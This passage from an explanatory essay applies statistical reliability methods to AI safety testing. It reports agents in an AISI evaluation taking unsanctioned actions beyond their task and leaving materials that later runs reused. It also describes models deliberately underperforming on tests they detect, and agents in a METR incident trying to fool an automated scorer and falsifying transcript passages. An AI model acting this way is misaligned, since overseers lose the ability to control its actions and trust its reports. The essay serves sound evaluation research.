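If the runs were independent and equally risky, the 95 percent interval would be 4.0 to 14.6 percent. But the models differed considerably:

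| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The overall rate of 8.2 percent therefore depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been 21 percent.

Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives about 16 actions per 100 runs, but the 19 should not count as independent evidence. AISI explains that most of them belonged to one sustained line of activity, in which an agent that had already gone beyond its task took several further actions toward the same goal. The runs were also connected, because one agent left messages and materials in public that later agents found and reused.

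This makes the intervals in the table too narrow, and the rates may be too high for a run in isolation. If, to use an invented figure, only three of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went wrong would have done so without help from the traces of earlier runs, the rate for an isolated run would be 3 in 43, or 7 percent. Repeating the challenge with every run sealed off from those traces would fix both problems.

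The stopping was also related to risk. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the security alert. Any run still under way then had less time to go wrong, and it may have been riskier than average because the earlier agents' materials were already available. Counting such runs as safe would make the estimated rate too low.

#### Why 8.2 percent is not a deployment rate

To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. Customers cannot buy the models in that configuration. The challenge was also difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct.

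There is also a selection effect. This evaluation became public because something went wrong in it. If AISI had run 19 other evaluations of the same size without any such actions, the combined rate would be 10 in 2,440, or 0.4 percent. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed, which could raise that figure.

The 8.2 percent figure is not a harm rate if harm means actual damage. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, though it adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on an alert person. The result does establish that current agents can behave this way without being told to, and that conclusion doesn't require a denominator.

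### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might respond differently because it is being tested, whereas the liver of a patient in a drug trial will not, even if she guesses which treatment she is receiving. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

In the simplest case, a model recognises some share of its tests and behaves safely in all of those. This weakens a clean result as much as a judge that misses the same share of harmful outputs. If the model recognises 80 percent of 520 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is again 2.9 percent, and if it recognises all of them, the test gives no bound.

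More tests of the same kind may not help. If a model follows a single safe policy whenever it detects a test, thousands of clean results may reveal only that policy. Kaur argues that this limits the combined evidence from all the sources, not just the evidence from each one.

The problem also weakens the reference models that Kaur recommends for measuring how good a red-team campaign is. In the earlier example, a campaign that broke 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones divided the odds that a system was unsafe by nine when it failed to break that system. If unsafe systems recognised half of all campaigns and behaved well during them, the campaign would break only 45 percent of unsafe systems. A failed campaign would then divide the odds by about 1.6.

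Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate, because an agent that thinks it is in a game may do things it would avoid if it knew real people were involved. AISI could not be certain when its agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. We therefore can't say whether such beliefs made the agents more or less dangerous than they would be outside a test.

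In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' beliefs about the test clearly affected what they did. METR found that they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject solutions obtained by the wrong method, and many worked on ways to fool it. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages the agents had falsified, though all the falsifications it saw were small. Medical statisticians rarely have to worry about patients altering their own records, but people testing AI agents need logs that the agents cannot access.

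To measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, testers can run the same scenarios with and without obvious signs of a test, assigned at random, and compare the failure rates. A difference shows that the signs affect the failure rate, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that recognition has no effect, because the model may have noticed a sign that the testers forgot to remove.

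Even a model that never recognised a test could behave differently in deployment, because real queries differ from test prompts. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks imitate attacks poorly. Sampling tests from real conversations fixes this mismatch only for ordinary users.

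### Can testing establish very high reliability?

Even if every assumption held, some harm rates would be too low to measure by testing. Engineers debated this problem for aircraft software more than thirty years ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

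Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years. One failure would not be enough for a precise estimate. Reliability growth models did not make testing feasible either. Extending the trends from six test programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

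Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe after a test without failures. If the failure rate is constant and the analyst begins with no knowledge of it, the probability that a system that has run for time t₀ without failing will last a further time t is

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the formula gives a probability of one half, so a system that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. Likewise, an AI agent with 3,000 clean runs has an even chance of getting through the next 3,000, but only a 9 percent chance of getting through the next 30,000.

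An analyst with a strong prior can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, an analyst wants even odds that a system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. With a simple form of prior, the analyst must have believed before the test that the system had even odds of lasting 999,000 hours, so the test adds only 1,000 hours to that figure.

A developer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next model. If its method has produced ten safe models and no unsafe ones, the uniform prior used earlier for clean tests gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will be unsafe. This assumes that the next model resembles the others, which is doubtful when developers add new abilities each time. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough.

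The conclusion has had some influence on practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, recommends probabilistic testing but says it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

#### Starting with a chance of perfection

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but it was still uncertain whether the test equipment and the judgment of each result could be trusted. They also recommended that analysts consider the probability that a program has no relevant faults, which they called the probability of perfection. Careful design and formal proofs are evidence that a program has no such faults, but not evidence for any particular failure rate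 above zero.

Conservative Bayesian methods offer a way to use such a probability. The analyst states only one part of the prior, such as a probability θ that the system cannot fail. The method then arranges the rest of the prior in the least favourable way. If the remaining probability sits on a single failure rate x, and the system has passed n trials, the chance that it will pass m more is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(n + m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n]

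The method reports the lowest value of this expression over all possible x. With θ at 50 percent, the results are much better than those from a prior with no knowledge:

| Future trials, compared with the clean test | Chance of no failure, starting with no knowledge | Lowest chance of no failure, with θ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 50% | 83% |
| 10 times as many | 9% | 60% |
| 1,000 times as many | 0.1% | 50% |

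The chance of no failure never falls below θ, however long the system runs. This answers the 1993 argument because it allows a claim about a whole lifetime of use after a test of feasible length. But the analyst has to justify θ with something other than the test. A mathematical proof might be enough for a few lines of code that shut down a reactor.

I doubt anyone could justify a high θ for a chatbot, because a language model samples its words from a probability distribution that usually gives at least a tiny probability to a harmful answer. A high θ makes more sense for harms that something outside the model prevents. For example, an agent without access to a payment system cannot transfer money unless it finds a way to get access. The July incidents are a reason not to set θ too close to 100 percent even in these cases.

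Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers responded to their argument by wanting to abandon probabilities for design faults altogether, while others took it as a defence of certifying systems without the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both responses, arguing that a calculation that shows little reason for confidence is still useful. Such calculations seem useful for catastrophic harms from AI too.

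### Where the borrowed methods work

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their argument, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than the systems normally run. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test takes 16 days. They thought this exception was of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. They also noted that equipment costs rarely allowed more than ten copies.

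Low failure rates are easier to demonstrate by testing for many AI systems than for aircraft. A company may use an agent a few hundred times a month, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If each trial takes ten minutes and 10,000 run in parallel, the test takes 50 hours. It would be expensive, and the judge scoring the trials would have to be extremely reliable.

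AI testers can also rerun a model from exactly the same starting point with and without a new safeguard, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. The assumptions behind the binomial model can nearly hold when testers freeze the AI model, its safeguards and its tools, start every trial in a fresh environment and fix the number of trials in advance. The randomness then comes mostly from the AI model's sampling and the testers' choice of cases, both of which the testers control.

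Tests for fairly common harms need not be large, so Kaur disputes the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If the elevated harm rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, 458 trials without harm shift the odds tenfold toward the acceptable rate.

An insurance company that uses an agent to process claims could apply these methods directly. It might draw 3,000 past claims at random, run each one in a sealed copy of its system and have people check the results. If they found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be 0.1 percent for that version of the agent on claims like those. At 50,000 claims a month, that bound still allows up to 50 serious errors. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the model.
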